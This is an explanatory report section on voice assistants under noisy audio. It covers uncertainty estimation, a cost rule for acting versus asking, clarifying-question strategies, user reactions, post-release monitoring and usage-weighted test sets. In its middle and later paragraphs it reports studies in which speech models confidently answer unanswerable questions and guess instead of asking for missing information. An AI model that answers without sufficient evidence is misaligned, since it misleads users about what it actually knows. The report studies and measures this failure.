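For models that answer from the audio without a transcript, the evidence on poor input comes from removing the audio rather than varying the noise. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four such models on multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Without the audio, this fell to about 63%, so confidence was least useful when the models had the least information. Asking the models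 whether the audio supported their answers worked worse than using their confidence. The study measured how well confidence ranks answers, not whether it is calibrated.

In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems questions that could not be answered from recordings of people reading passages aloud. The instructions allowed the systems to say they did not know. Qwen2-Audio still answered 69.8% of the unanswerable questions, and a text model working from Whisper transcripts answered 67.7%.

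A common way to detect guessing is to run a model several times and see whether its answers differ. This failed with Qwen2-Audio, which gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 92% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity before it replied did better, scoring 77% on the scale that Grace and Wang used. But that figure is uncertain, because the researchers picked the best of 16 versions of the classifier and the model had handled only 25 of the 235 questions correctly.

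### When to act and when to ask

Suppose a question costs the user 1 unit of trouble, a wrong action costs C units, and a right action costs nothing. If the chance of error is p, acting costs p × C on average. Acting is better than asking when:

p × C < 1, or p < 1 ÷ C

If a wrong action is ten times as bad as asking the user a question, the assistant should act only when the chance of error is below 10%.

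An assistant should decide whether to act based on the chance of a wrong action, which can be lower than the chance of a wrong word. Suppose a recogniser is 98% sure of each of the seven words in "Turn off the kitchen light at ten", and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong word is 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%. But if only "off", "kitchen" and "ten" affect the outcome, the chance of a wrong action is 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%. If the assistant's threshold for asking the user lies between these two figures, it should act, although it would ask if it counted every word.

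Equally noisy audio can justify different responses to different requests. Playing the wrong song might be only twice as bad as asking the user a question, because the user can say "stop", so the assistant should play its best guess unless the chance of error exceeds 50%. Unlocking the front door by mistake might be 1,000 times as bad as asking, which lowers the limit to 0.1%.

This simple rule assumes that a question always settles the matter. In a noisy kitchen, the assistant may mishear the reply too. Suppose 5% of requests still end in a wrong action after a question, so that asking costs 1 + 0.05 × C. Suppose also that the user could do the task on a phone instead, at a cost of 5 units. With an 8% chance of error, the average costs are:

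| Request | Act | Ask | Use the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song (C = 2) | 0.16 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Switch off a light (C = 10) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Unlock the door (C = 1,000) | 80 | 51 | 5 |

The assistant should play the song and switch off the light, but it should neither act on the door request nor ask about it aloud. Speech heard over that fan is too unreliable for controlling the door, and another spoken question would not help because the assistant would have to hear the answer over the same fan.

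Poor calibration matters most for decisions near the threshold between acting and asking. If the assistant calculates an 8% chance of error when the true chance is 25%, playing the song is still right, with an expected loss of 0.5. But switching off the light has an expected loss of 2.5, so the assistant should have asked first.

### What to ask

An assistant that does not act has several options.

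| Response | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the whole request again | A brief noise that covered most of it | The same noise may cover the repeat |
| Confirm one detail ("Fifteen Oak Street?") | One likely guess about one important word | A distracted user may agree to a mistake |
| Offer choices ("One-five or five-zero?") | Two or three likely candidates | The right answer may not be among them |
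| Switch to a screen | Noise that continues | Needs a screen and a free hand |
| Refuse | Dangerous actions with no safer route | The task remains undone |

A yes-or-no question helps in noise because the recogniser has to distinguish only two likely replies. Offering choices helps only if they sound different, so the example spells out the digits instead of repeating "fifteen" and "fifty".

The best question to ask the user also depends on why recognition failed. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, distinguish words obscured by noise from words that were clear but unfamiliar to the recogniser, such as a rare name. Repeating the word may help if noise obscured it, but spelling it is better if it was unfamiliar. They added small detectors to the recogniser Parakeet for each kind of error and for skipped words, and used a language model to choose the question.

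In noise and other distortions, the detector for obscured words found 52% of the errors and a standard confidence measure found 42%, with both wrongly flagging the same share of correct words, about 10%. If those false alarms were independent, about half of all perfectly recognised seven-word requests would contain at least one, so an assistant that asked about every flagged word would ask far too often.

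#### How often asking recovers the task

Peng and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of clarifying questions. On noisy speech from financial calls, the word error rate fell from 17.6% to 15.2% after one round and 12.1% after three. They also had a language model rate an assistant's replies to distorted spoken instructions. By those ratings, clarification recovered about 78% of the quality lost to distortion.

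Those users were simulated, and a synthesiser spoke their replies in a clear voice. In a test on Indian English, the improvement shrank by about a third when the replies had the original speaker's accent. Continuing noise could reduce it further. On clean read speech, having a language model correct the transcript without asking anything worked as well as asking questions.

Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, ask the speaker to repeat only the doubtful part, with a question such as "I didn't catch what you said between 'L' and 'R'". Their system estimates how many errors a repetition would correct at each token:

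m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the probability of an error that clearer sound would fix, d is the probability that this error is skipped words, and ℓ is the expected number of skipped words. With e = 0.8, d = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, a repetition would correct 0.8 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.6 errors on average. The system compares this benefit with a fixed penalty for interrupting plus a penalty for each repeated word, much like the act-or-ask rule.

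The researchers trained the system by comparing the recogniser's output from a distant microphone with its output from one near the speaker's mouth. This taught the system to ignore errors that repeating the words would not fix, such as confusion between words that sound identical.

In office meetings, asking for clarification removed 16% of the word errors when the simulated reply came from the close microphone and 23% when it came from a synthesiser. At noisier dinner parties, the figures were 13% and 18%. A language model that corrected the transcripts without asking removed only 5 or 6%. But the meeting results required about five interruptions a minute, which few people would accept in conversation. A voice assistant handles one short request at a time, so a single question might be enough.

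Many models do not ask for missing information at all. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the words that contained the answer from spoken questions and passages. They gave a model 1 point for asking about the missing information, half a point for a general refusal and nothing for a guess. Scored out of 100, Gemini 2.5 got 63 on one collection and 11 on the other, while GPT-4o got 25 and 36. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77% of the questions on the first collection correctly when the key words were present, but scored only 1 out of 100 when they were missing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ask more often.

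A good question does not guarantee that the task succeeds, so Ivry and colleagues recommend testing a targeted question, such as "What is the street number?", against a request to repeat everything.

#### How users respond

An assistant can ask clarifying questions without annoying people. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered an assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the result. They did not trust the assistant significantly more, and they rated its answers about equally useful (5.6 against 5.4). People may be less patient when an assistant asks them to repeat something they have just said.

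Many users already try to correct misunderstandings themselves. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) surveyed speakers of American English dialects about speech technology that misunderstood them. About 83% said they repeated themselves, 27% imitated the assistant's way of speaking and 22% asked somebody else to operate the device. More than 80% expected the technology to understand them at least three quarters of the time. The survey concerned dialect rather than noise, but repeating a request is an equally obvious response in a noisy room.

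Repeating a request often fails to fix a misunderstanding. In the homes that Mahmood and colleagues studied, older adults' attempts to correct an error typically did not address the original misunderstanding and led to further errors. Alexa gave them little indication of what it had misunderstood. A question about one detail shows the user which part to correct.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cannot show how the mix of rooms, noises and users will change. A company can monitor these changes in several ways, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

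The most direct way to measure the failure rate is to ask some users for permission to keep a random sample of their requests, and to have people transcribe them. With 400 requests and a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The sample should include sounds that the device rejected, since some of them will be genuine requests. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse, but comparing statistics for the two groups, such as how often they repeat a request, can reveal this without anyone listening to recordings of those who refused.

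Retries and cancelled actions are easier to count. A similar request within half a minute suggests that the first one failed, and a user switching a light back on at once suggests that the assistant should not have turned it off. But some users change their minds, and others give up without trying again, so the counts are better for detecting a change than for measuring the failure rate. If retries double in the week after an update, for example, something has probably gone wrong.

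Devices can also report an estimated SNR for each request without sending audio. If 30% of requests but only 10% of test recordings have an SNR below 5 dB, the test is easier than actual use.

Even if these figures look normal, developers should test again after a new microphone or case, a new recogniser, a launch in another language, or the first hot month, when people turn on fans. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings separates the effect of an update from a change in the users. Developers should also recheck the confidence scores after an update, because a threshold that meant a 10% chance of error in the old recogniser may mean 20% in the new one.

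### Building a test set from operating conditions

A good test set starts with a survey of where people use the device, how far away they stand and what else is making noise. The survey should count requests rather than homes, because one busy kitchen may produce more requests than ten quiet bedrooms. It should also include people who have stopped using the device, because the device no longer records the conditions that made them stop.

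Suppose the survey finds four main conditions, and testers measure how often requests fail in each.

| Condition | Share of requests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 50% | 4% |
| Television on | 25% | 12% |
| Extractor fan | 20% | 15% |
| Fan and a second talker, across the room | 5% | 50% |

The failure rate that users experience is the average weighted by use:

0.50 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% + 0.20 × 15% + 0.05 × 50% = 10.5%

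A test in the quiet room alone would give 4%, and an unweighted average of the four conditions would give about 20%. The weighted figure is the best single estimate, but it doesn't show that half the requests fail in one condition. Testers should report that condition separately, along with the 90th-percentile error rate within each condition.

Testers should make the same number of recordings in each condition, rather than matching each condition's share of requests. In a proportional test of 1,000 requests, a 5% share would leave only 50 for the worst condition, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 400 recordings in each condition, that margin falls to about 5 points, and the testers can weight the results by share afterwards. If monitoring shows that the shares have changed, they can update the weighted failure rate without new recordings. For example, if the worst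 condition grows to 15% of requests and the quiet room shrinks to 40%, the rate rises to 15.1%.

Tests should use real human voices. Nesterenko and colleagues used a synthetic voice and human voices to ask a system the same unanswerable questions about passages. The system, which used Whisper to transcribe the speech for a text model, answered 11.1% of the questions with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with the human ones, largely because Whisper transcribed the synthetic voice more accurately. A developer who had tested only with synthetic speech would have concluded that the system usually handled unanswerable questions correctly.
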